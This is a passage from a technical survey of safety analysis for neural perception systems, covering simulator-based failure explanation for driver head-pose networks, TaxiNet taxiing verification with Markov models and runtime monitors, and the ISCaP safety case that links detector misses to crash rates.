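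The weakness of this step is the small number of pictures. PART learns from at most 25 failing and 25 passing pictures, while the detailed simulator has 23 settings, so some settings could separate the two groups by chance.

### Tests on head pose and facial landmarks

The researchers tested SEDE on three networks. Two classify head pose into nine classes, and the third locates 27 landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. Developers use both functions to detect drowsy drivers. The researchers trained one head-pose network and the landmark network mostly on images from a simple simulator, IEE-Faces, and the other head-pose network on images from the more detailed IEE-Humans. They then trained all three further on real photographs.

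HUDD produced 31 clusters from the networks' errors on real photographs. PaiR generated pictures for 27 of these clusters, DeepNSGA-II for 26 and NSGA-II for 23. SEDE found no failing pictures for one of PaiR's 27 clusters, which left 26.

For each of the 26 expressions, the researchers generated 500 new pictures that matched it and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy on random simulated pictures:

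| Network | Random pictures | Pictures matching an expression |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower than on random pictures in 25 of the 26 regions, and in the worst region it fell by about 80 percentage points. Some regions are much more useful to a safety engineer than others. A condition that lowers accuracy to 6.2% almost guarantees an error, but if a condition only lowers it from 87.0% to 79.8%, the classifier still gets about four out of five pictures right, and other causes of error may matter more.

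This experiment confirms that the rules work in the simulator. A separate experiment tested their value on real photographs. The researchers generated 50 pictures for each analysed cluster, added them to the training data and retrained the networks. They compared this with adding the same number of random simulated pictures, and with using HUDD to select the random pictures closest to its clusters. These are the average accuracies on real photographs:

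| Network | Before | Random pictures | Selected by HUDD | Generated by SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE's largest gain was 18.65 percentage points. Random pictures made two of the networks worse, so extra simulated data alone can't explain the gains. In the original HUDD experiments, by contrast, extra data explained most of the improvement. HUDD's selection raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but it beat the best method that did not use clusters by only 0.3 to 2.1 points.

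The head-pose results come from 500 photographs of one person, taken in front of a games console sensor instead of in a car. The training photographs showed one other person. A gain of 18.65 points on one face is encouraging, but it might be much smaller or larger on others. The researchers also retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy, which makes all the retrained networks look somewhat better than they are. The best head-pose network still misclassified 30% of the photographs, far too many for a system that has to warn distracted drivers.

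### From a rule to a line in a failure modes table

A rule lets engineers estimate how often a dangerous condition occurs, which they can't do with a folder of pictures. An example, with invented numbers, is "head turned more than 60 degrees and light above 45 degrees".

Engineers record 1,000 hours of ordinary driving. The drivers' heads are turned more than 60 degrees for 15 hours, and for 3 of those hours, or 0.3% of driving time, the light also comes from above 45 degrees. Most of those 3 hours is quick glances over the shoulder, but 200 of the turns last more than two seconds, long enough for the system to warn the driver. If the network gives the wrong head pose throughout 60% of these 200 turns, the system misses 120 warnings in 1,000 hours, or about one every eight hours.

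The engineers can now fill in a row of the failure modes table. The second row uses an example from Attaoui and colleagues, in which a network that detects unattended children mistakes a bag in a child seat for a child. The frequency in this row is also invented.

| Component | Failure mode | Triggering condition | Frequency | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-pose network | Outputs "straight" for a driver looking away | Head turned over 60°, light above 45° | 0.3% of driving time, 120 missed warnings per 1,000 hours | Distracted driver gets no warning | Retrain, add a second camera |
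| Rear-seat network | Outputs "child" for a bag | Bag in a child seat | 5% of trips | False alarm | Retrain, add radar |

The bag occurs far more often, but Attaoui and colleagues class it as a false alarm rather than a hazard. A missed warning could contribute to a crash, so the rarer condition deserves more attention.

Fahmy and colleagues call the frequency of the triggering condition the probability of exposure. This frequency belongs in the SOTIF analysis and is different from exposure class E in ISO 26262, which rates how common the driving situation is. A distracted driver is in danger on almost any busy road, so E could be 4 even though the triggering condition holds only 0.3% of the time.

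The estimate also needs measurements from a source other than the tested network, because the network gets the head pose wrong in these cases. Engineers could use a separate motion tracker or have people label a sample of the recordings. They should count how often the two parts of the condition occur together, because multiplying their separate frequencies would give the wrong answer if, for example, drivers turn their heads more often in daytime traffic.

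An unnecessary condition in a rule can make a danger look rarer than it is. If the light in the example makes no difference, the rule should be just "head turned more than 60 degrees", which holds for 1.5% of driving time, five times as much as the original rule. Engineers can check this by simulating turned heads in low light. If the network fails just as often, they should remove the light from the rule.

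The error rate measured in the simulator also needs adjusting before it goes into the table. The researchers chose random values from the whole range that a rule allows, so turns of 65 and 85 degrees might be equally common in the simulator. On the road, most turns beyond 60 degrees may be only slightly beyond it, and the network could do better on those.

### What the simulator leaves out

The head-pose network trained with IEE-Faces was right for 87% of random simulated pictures but only 52% of real photographs. Many of its errors on real photographs must therefore come from something rare or missing in the simulator. SEDE can describe these errors only as far as the simulator can reproduce them.

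SEDE may have found no failing pictures for one cluster because the simulator can't draw jewellery, which Fahmy and colleagues suspect caused the errors. HUDD's earlier clusters included errors linked to visible white teeth and narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the engineers also couldn't control in the simulators.

When a cluster is lost, engineers at least know they have to look at the photographs themselves. It would be worse if SEDE produced a rule with the wrong cause. Suppose long hair hides one eye in the photographs, but the simulator only has people with short hair. Turning the head also hides an eye and might produce a similar heatmap, so SEDE could wrongly attribute the failures to head angle. To catch this, engineers could photograph new people in the conditions the rule describes and check whether the network fails as often as in the simulator.

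Clusters that mix causes create a similar problem. SEDE uses HUDD's clusters and treats all the images in a cluster as having the same cause. If a third of the images have a different cause, the search may reproduce only the main one, and the rule will then leave out the other. Attaoui and colleagues suggest combining SEDE with the best of their clustering methods. This would require some redesign, since SEDE currently uses heatmaps to decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster.

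The searches are also slow. The average times add up to 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 hours with the detailed one, apparently for each cluster. Engineers can process the clusters in parallel, but they would have to repeat the searches whenever retraining changes the network's errors.

### Describing failures in words

Newer methods avoid the simulator by using vision-language models to describe real failure images. Many rely on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. The lists for a picture of a truck and the phrase "an image of a truck" are similar, so a program can compare lists to find the phrases that fit a picture best.

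In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to examine a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and dogs. They learned a function that converts the network's internal representation of an image into CLIP's representation. They could then test whether an image's representation was closer to, say, "wheels" than to "wings", and compare the results for correct and wrong outputs.

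The network misclassified 163 of 5,000 test pictures, and the researchers analysed the 145 that CLIP classified correctly. In 61 of these, the network's internal description already fitted the wrong class. In the other 84, it fitted the right class, but the last layer still assigned the wrong label. For trucks, the errors in the description mainly involved wheels and text. This finding rests on only eight pictures, so two pictures account for a difference of 25 percentage points. The method also depends on people to list the relevant concepts, and the researchers tested it on only one network and one data set.

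*Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes SemaLens, a wider set of tools for safety-critical systems that uses the same kind of conversion. SemaLens would also generate test images from written requirements and check camera images against requirements during operation. For detectors, describing the whole image is often not enough, because a detector can find three pedestrians and miss a fourth. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore has a language model suggest possible failure patterns and a vision-language model check them against particular regions of the image. It includes a set of real detector failures that experts have grouped and marked, so researchers can compare a program's groups with the experts'.

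As with the blue vehicles in the SeFaR tests, a feature that many failures share may be just as common among correctly classified images. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, address this with the concept failure ratio:

CFR(concept) = number of misclassified images with the concept / number of all images with the concept

If 400 images show sunglasses and the network misclassifies 60 of them, its error rate on those images is 0.15. Engineers could compare this with the network's overall error rate and then separately estimate how many drivers wear sunglasses.

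The researchers use the ratio differently, as one of several inputs to a program that selects unlabelled images for people to check. The program selected 500 of 50,000 ImageNet test images, and these revealed about 405 distinct faults, compared with about 380 for the next-best method. A "fault" here is a cluster of failure images, so the count depends on how well automatic clustering separates different causes.

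A more serious limitation for hazard analysis is that the researchers compute the ratio from training images. The head-pose network in the HUDD study classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 44% of its test images. A ratio based on training images could make a dangerous condition look harmless, so engineers should compute it from labelled images that the network was not trained on.

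Words are also less precise than simulator settings. An engineer can't tell from "turned head" whether the errors start at 30 or 60 degrees, and how often the condition occurs depends heavily on that angle. But a vision-language model can name things that a simulator can't render. For the cluster that SEDE lost, it might output "earrings", and engineers could then count how many drivers in their recordings wear them.

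## From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway: the TaxiNet aircraft system

Engineers can multiply frequencies to estimate how often a distracted driver gets no warning, because a missed warning doesn't change what the in-car camera records next. This doesn't work for a network that steers in a closed loop, because an error changes the vehicle's position, and the network may be more or less reliable at the new position.

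Several research teams have studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway.

### The taxiing loop

TaxiNet estimates two numbers from each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

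### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, researchers at Boeing and two Californian universities connected TaxiNet to the flight simulator X-Plane and used VerifAI to vary the time of day (from 6 am to 6 pm), the rain and the clouds (six settings). The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

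In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The 9.1% does not apply to ordinary taxiing, because an aircraft would rarely start so far off course. But the runs were sampled at random from a stated range of conditions, so 9.1% is a valid failure rate for that range, unlike the share of failures in a directed search.

Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes:

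- In the early morning, the light was dim and the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline.
- About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off the runway.
- On cloudless afternoons, performance went up and down by the hour, although the pictures were bright and clear.

The researchers suspected that the fluctuations came from the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. They repeated the cloudless runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. Because only the shadow changed, this is stronger evidence than finding a feature that many failure images share. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time,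 so the controller did not cause the failures.

Next, the researchers retrained the network on new simulated pictures, using as many as in the original training set:

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions (Halton sampling) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

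The last network did better at the intersection but worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, the team further trained the network that had learned from random conditions, using added intersection pictures. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, so correcting one known failure can evidently cause others. The researchers consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment.

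### Replacing the camera and the network with error rates

Each simulated run covers one combination of conditions. To calculate a probability over all possible runs, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network in the model with a table of error rates. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had already done this for a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement.

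This kind of table needs classes, but TaxiNet outputs continuous numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divide the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five 3.2-metre positions: far left, left, centre, right and far right. They divide the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries about 11.7 degrees either side of straight. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

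They then count the network's outputs on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. The probability of output s′ when the true state is s is

α(s, s′) = number of images of state s with output s′ / number of images of state s

For example, 7,035 images show an aircraft heading straight. The network output "straight" for 4,748 of them, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Overall, it chose the correct position class for 62.4% of images and the correct heading class for 70.0%. These figures look worse than the underlying estimates, which were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average, because a small error can put an estimate in the wrong class. For instance, an aircraft 1.5 metres from the centreline is in the centre class, but an estimate of 1.7 metres counts as a misclassification.

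The table and simple rules for the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the exact probability that such a model ever reaches a given state. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the model represents the network only by its error rates.

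### Three positions worked by hand

In a second paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues use only three positions, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centreline. TaxiNet's output probabilities are then:

| True position | Output "left" | Output "centre" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.319 | 0.681 | 0 |
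| Centre | 0.002 | 0.962 | 0.036 |
| Right | 0 | 0.398 | 0.602 |

A simplified aircraft illustrates the calculation. It starts in the centre of the taxiway and steers left if the network outputs "right", right if the network outputs "left", and otherwise holds its course. After moving to the left, it still points left, so it leaves the taxiway at the next update unless the network outputs "left" and the controller steers it back to the centre. The same applies on the right.

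After one update, the aircraft is in the centre with probability 0.962, on the left with 0.036 and on the right with 0.002. The probability that it leaves the taxiway at the second update is

0.036 × 0.681 + 0.002 × 0.398 = 0.025

The probability that it first moves to the left at the second update is 0.962 × 0.036 = 0.0346, and for the right it is 0.962 × 0.002 = 0.0019. At the third update, it therefore leaves with probability

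0.0346 × 0.681 + 0.0019 × 0.398 = 0.024

After three updates, the total chance of leaving the taxiway is about 5.0%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the left side, where the network classifies the aircraft's position correctly only 31.9% of the time. If that accuracy rose to 90% and accuracy in the centre and on the right stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.9%.

### The probabilities and the run-time guard

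The full model has five positions and three headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot its results as curves, but they also publish the model itself. Calculating from it gives these approximate probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads straight:

| Updates | Guard | Leaves the taxiway | Turns more than 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4% | 0.8% |
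| 29 | No | 21% | 25% |
| 29 | Yes | 14% | 13% |

The guard rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The researchers built it by searching a separate set of 5,554 images for combinations of neuron values that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule sets limits on the outputs of seven neurons and covers 755 images. The selected rules rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 test images. On the rest, position accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% and heading accuracy from 70.0% to 76%. The system takes another image after a rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row.

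These modest gains in accuracy more than halved the probability of leaving the taxiway within three updates. An aircraft usually leaves the taxiway only after several errors in a row, so the effects of small reductions in each error rate multiply. Over 29 updates, the relative benefit is smaller.

The absolute numbers do not predict the risk for a real aircraft, because in the model a wrong command can move the aircraft a whole position class before the next picture. The version of the taxiing system in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) moves at 5 metres per second. At this speed, an aircraft pointing 23 degrees off course takes about 1.6 seconds to move 3.2 metres sideways, so 29 updates would last about 47 seconds. A controller that receives several pictures per second could correct many errors much sooner. Păsăreanu and colleagues left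 finer classes and validation by simulation for later work.

### Errors that persist from one frame to the next

The model draws every error independently, so if the aircraft is in the same state at two successive updates, an error at the first doesn't make an error at the second more likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the related assumptions that the test images are independent samples and that their distribution doesn't change over time. But the shadow in the X-Plane runs stayed in the picture for many frames, and the effects of darkness or a dirty lens would also last for many frames.

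In the most likely path off the taxiway within three updates, the aircraft turns right without reason (probability 0.266), holds that course when it should turn back (0.199) and does the same again at the far right (0.172). If these errors are independent, the probability of the whole path is 0.9%. But they could easily have a common cause, because a network that consistently estimates the heading too far to the left would make all three. In the extreme case, where the first error makes the other two certain, the probability is 26.6%, almost 30 times as high.

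The guard depends on the same assumption. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But a shadow could easily cause all ten, so the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this concern with simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle ahead in more frames prevented more collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

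### Bright and dark taxiways

In 2025, Watson and colleagues split Boeing's images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network was right for 964 bright images and wrongly output "heading left" for 44. For dark images, it was right for 499 and output "heading left" for 621.

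The researchers built a separate model for each condition and combined them in blocks of 20 updates. For comparison, a pooled model draws the lighting again at every update, as if it could switch between bright and dark from one picture to the next. These are the highest failure probabilities for aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and heading straight:

| Lighting over 40 updates | Probability of failure |
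|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one, but it is close to the average across both. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest were bright throughout, the average failure probability would be at most 0.57 × 55.1% + 0.43 × 3.0%, or about 33%. In this case, ignoring the dependence hardly changes the average but hides the fact that nearly all the failures happen in the dark. An engineer could therefore restrict the system to bright conditions, where the 3.0% may come largely from the 10% of starts that the calculation places as unfavourably as possible.

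The split removes only the dependence that lighting causes. The dark model still treats errors as independent from one update to the next, so it doesn't capture how an intersection or a tyre mark can cause errors for several seconds in a row.

The pooled figure is also well below the 47% that the 2023 model gives for both kinds of failure after only 29 updates. This may be because Watson and colleagues measured position and heading errors together, whereas the earlier model treats the two as independent. They advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is so abstract.

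### When the error rates are uncertain

Even if the errors were independent, their rates would still be estimates. None of the 398 images from the far left led to the output "right" or "far right", so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But with zero cases in 398, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the calculation didn't get beyond three updates in two hours. To get that far, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, which made little difference in a smaller test.

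Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise confusion-matrix models for ignoring differences within a class. Aircraft 1.7 and 4.7 metres to the right of the centreline both count as "right", but the network may recognise one much more reliably than the other. The researchers estimate how the error rate varies within each class and give the model checker a range for that rate. In driving-simulator tests of emergency braking with the detector YOLO11, their models did not overstate the car's safety, unlike simpler models.

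Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use ranges of error rates to build a shield, a program that blocks unsafe commands during operation. The shield uses the outputs so far to calculate how likely each position is under every error rate in the ranges, and permits a command only if it is probably safe in all of these cases. The error rates may change from update to update within their ranges, so the shield tolerates some persistent errors. The shield and its variants improved safety over existing methods on four test systems, including TaxiNet, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

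These ranges account for having too few images, but not for conditions missing from the images. If no image shows a wet taxiway at night, the true error rate there may lie far outside the range. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues use recordings from a new environment to calculate the probability that the old ranges still hold. An engineer could then report, for example, a 90% probability that the model is still valid and, if it is, a failure probability of at most 1%. They tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, neither of which involved an aircraft.

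### Which errors the aircraft can tolerate

In their second 2023 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues reverse the analysis. They assume the network may output anything at any time, and calculate which outputs keep the aircraft safe. This requires no images or error rates.

They first check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value and mark every situation in which the aircraft fails. Working backwards, they also mark situations that lead to failure whatever the network outputs next. They assume that the network never produces an output that leads to a marked situation. This is the weakest possible assumption because it forbids no safe output.

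With three positions and three headings, the network has nine possible outputs. The number it may safely produce depends on the aircraft's true state:

| True state | Safe commands | Tolerated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Left, heading straight | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Left, heading left | Right only | 3 of 9 |

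The right side mirrors the left. An aircraft on the right and heading right has to turn left at once. The controller still turns it left if the network mistakes its position for centre or its heading for straight, but not both. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, no single error is dangerous, but an error can take it to a state where fewer errors are safe.

Combining these requirements with the measured error rates shows where TaxiNet most needs to improve. If errors in position and heading are independent, the network gives a tolerated output 97% of the time when the aircraft is on the left and heading left, but only 74% of the time when it is on the right and heading right. Both classes are correct in just 31% of cases there, so accuracy alone would overstate the danger, but a 26% chance of a dangerous output is still very high. Developers could add training pictures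 of aircraft heading right. According to the researchers, Boeing uses the derived requirements to help specify what the network must do.

The researchers also turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the aircraft when the network's outputs violate the assumption. The true position is unknown during operation, so the monitor uses only the sequence of outputs. Using PRISM, they confirmed that the monitored aircraft never fails in the model. However, the monitor will almost certainly stop the aircraft eventually. A more accurate network delays the stop.

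This guarantee depends heavily on the simplified aircraft model, in which the aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded. The monitor can therefore calculate the aircraft's position from past commands, without the camera. A gust of wind or uneven braking would push a real aircraft away from the calculated position, and the monitor might then permit a dangerous command.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) work out, partly from data, which network outputs a lane-keeping car can tolerate. They fit a simple formula to the network's typical estimates and calculate how far an estimate can deviate from it before the car becomes unsafe. They then measure how often the real network stays within that limit. In some conditions it did so more than 90% of the time, but in others the match was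 poor. Engineers can use these results to decide where to look for failures.

For a taxiing aircraft, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets a limit on the size of the network's errors, based on measured errors, and assumes the worst error within that limit at every moment. This is more cautious than using measured error rates, but less cautious than assuming the network can be arbitrarily wrong. The paper then calculates a set of starting states from which the aircraft is certain to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The calculation allows errors to persist indefinitely, so errors in different frames don't have to be independent. But a single error above the limit, such as one caused by a runway intersection, invalidates the guarantee.

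## A safety argument that ties a detector's errors to crash rates

The TaxiNet calculations cover one manoeuvre. A safety case for a car has to cover every situation in which a perception error could cause a crash, and it often doesn't link the detector's error rate to the crash rate. For example, one published template for autonomous systems includes a sample claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the 87% affects the number of crashes.

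*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier DENSO, uses this example to introduce ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), a template that fills the gap. ISCaP starts from an upper limit on the probability of a crash and breaks it down mathematically into limits that engineers can test on single frames. Evidence that the perception component meets those limits belongs in a separate argument, which engineers can build with methods such as AMLAS.

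### Misperceptions and hazardous patterns

A frame is one sensor image together with the component's output for it. If the output is wrong, the frame is a misperception. The term covers misclassifications, missed objects, detections of objects that aren't there, and objects placed in the wrong location.

A single misperception rarely causes a crash, so Salay and colleagues define error patterns. A frame pattern describes an error in one frame, such as "misses a vehicle within 20 metres". A misperception pattern describes errors over a stretch of driving, such as "misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames".

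A hazardous misperception pattern consists of a scenario in which a certain behaviour of the car would end in a crash, and the set of error sequences that would cause this behaviour. In the researchers' main example, a car is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. The hazardous behaviour is starting the turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The detector could cause this by missing the oncoming car for several frames, or by misjudging its position so that the system calculates too low a speed. The same errors would be harmless if the car were parked instead of waiting to turn.

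### Breaking down the crash limit

The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by a misperception. ISCaP first splits this probability by hazard:

P(crash) = P(crash outside all listed patterns) + Σ_i P(crash in pattern i)

The sum is valid only if the patterns do not overlap. If two overlap, engineers can define a third pattern for the overlap and remove it from the other two.

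Let S_i be the scenario and M_i the error sequences of pattern i. The chain rule of probability splits each term into three factors:

P(crash in pattern i) = P(crash | S_i, M_i) · P(M_i | S_i) · P(S_i)

These are, from left to right, the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure. Engineers can estimate the crash rate by simulating the scenario, injecting the errors and counting the crashes, or they can set it to 1 to be cautious. The exposure is how often the car gets into the scenario, which the hazard analysis of the whole car should already contain.

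Only the misperception rate depends much on the detector, and it varies with the viewing conditions V_j, such as rain or darkness:

P(M_i | S_i) = Σ_j P(M_i | S_i, V_j) · P(V_j | S_i)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car turns left across oncoming traffic once every 10 kilometres, and that it rains during 10% of these turns. The detector produces a hazardous error sequence in 1 of 10,000 turns in rain and 1 of 1,000,000 in dry weather. The misperception rate is then 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.000011 per turn. If the oncoming driver avoids a crash in half of these cases, the car crashes about once every 183,000 turns, or 1.8 million kilometres. Rain accounts for 92% of the risk, so improving the detector in dry weather would hardly help.

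The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because developers test detectors one frame at a time. It uses a formula, which the researchers call a linking expression, to calculate the probability of a hazardous sequence from the error rate per frame. The right formula depends on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues argue that rain disturbs each measurement of the oncoming car's position separately, so the errors can be treated as independent. But if the car's paint reflects the sensor's signal badly, the error will recur in every frame.

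ISCaP also requires evidence that the list of error sequences is complete, meaning that misperception practically never causes a crash in the scenario unless one of the listed sequences occurs. Engineers can check this by simulating many random runs of the scenario and looking for misperception-caused crashes in which no listed sequence occurred.

### Where the conditions and patterns come from

The breakdown is only as good as its lists of viewing conditions and error patterns. For the conditions, Salay and colleagues suggest CV-HAZOP, the checklist that Hu and colleagues used to choose image changes for their experiment with human viewers. CV-HAZOP adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. Analysts model the process of seeing, from the light source through the air and the object to the camera and the software, and apply guide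 words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each part. For example, "more" applied to the light source might give glare, and "less" applied to the transparency of the air might give fog.

Engineers then remove the entries that don't apply to the task, the operational design domain or the scenario, and combine the rest into a manageable set of conditions. They can get the frequency of rain from weather services and the share of white lorries from vehicle sales figures. If a condition is related to the scenario, as rain is to slippery roads, they should estimate its frequency within that scenario.

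Engineers can analyze the error patterns with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), or with a version of FMEA designed for classifiers. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed such a version, classification FMEA, in 2019. Its failure modes are wrong labels. Analysts work out what the car would do if, for example, its classifier classified a pedestrian as a lamp post, and how serious that would be.

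Both methods depend on what the analysts think of. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) applies guide words to the road itself. Its method, GOBI, combines them with an organised vocabulary of traffic concepts to find rare hazards. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) extends the analysis of error patterns over time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the SOTIF standard recommends looking for insufficiencies in a system's architecture but gives no concrete method, and they classify sequences of errors for this purpose.

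### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one hazard in full. A car with a top speed of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car in a small city. The moving car's detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames per second from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The argument would be the same for camera images.

The car should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 metres behind the obstacle, a stopped car. This takes about 35 metres and 55 frames from 40 km/h. If the detector misses the obstacle for too long, the system stops braking, and the car then has to brake harder, at up to 2.86 m/s², to make up for the lost distance. The researchers used physics and simulation to calculate that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds. In this worst case, the car has already slowed to about 28 km/h and is 19.65 metres from the obstacle when it starts to accelerate.

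An interruption of 0.48 seconds corresponds to five frames. But the car also has a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects between frames and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash, if a single new detection is enough to resume braking. Many trackers require several detections before they accept a new object, and with one of those, fewer misses could be enough.

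To keep the calculation simple, the researchers count any 14 misses among the 55 frames as hazardous, even if they are scattered. They also set the crash rate to 1. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the misperception rate is at most

Σ_{l=14}^{55} C(55, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(55 − l)

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. The researchers tested the detector on recorded frames from the German city of Karlsruhe, which belong to the public collection KITTI. They distinguished only two viewing conditions. A scene is crowded if it contains more than ten objects within 40 metres, and otherwise normal.

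| | Normal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on how common the condition is | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share (99% setting) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the misperception rate | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two conditions gives a misperception rate of at most 0.0001, so the car hits at most 1 in 10,000 stopped cars. The researchers assume a junction every 500 metres with one stopped car at each, which gives an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. This limit covers only one hazard, and it is far too weak to show that the car is safe, because many people drive more than 5,000 kilometres a year.

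Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. Its miss rate was 4.5%, but with only 67 crowded frames, the researchers have to allow for a true rate of 11%. The formula greatly magnifies that difference because a crash takes 14 misses. If they had found the same 4.5% in 1,479 crowded frames, the overall limit would be almost nine times lower. The result is therefore a reason to collect more crowded frames rather than evidence that crowds are dangerous.

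The assumption that misses are independent matters even more. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it, much as a persistent shadow could mislead TaxiNet for many frames. If 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles were a trailer of a type that the detector never recognises, the car would hit at least 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles, ten times the calculated limit, while the average miss rate per frame would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

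### How many frames an estimate needs

The miss rates in the table are what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware performance metrics. A standard metric counts every missed or invented object. A risk-aware metric counts only the errors that belong to a hazardous pattern, and engineers calculate it separately for each scenario and viewing condition:

m = number of test frames with the hazardous error / N

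Here N is the number of test frames for that scenario and condition. Because a sample can be lucky, the researchers add a margin:

upper limit = m + z · √(m(1 − m) / N)

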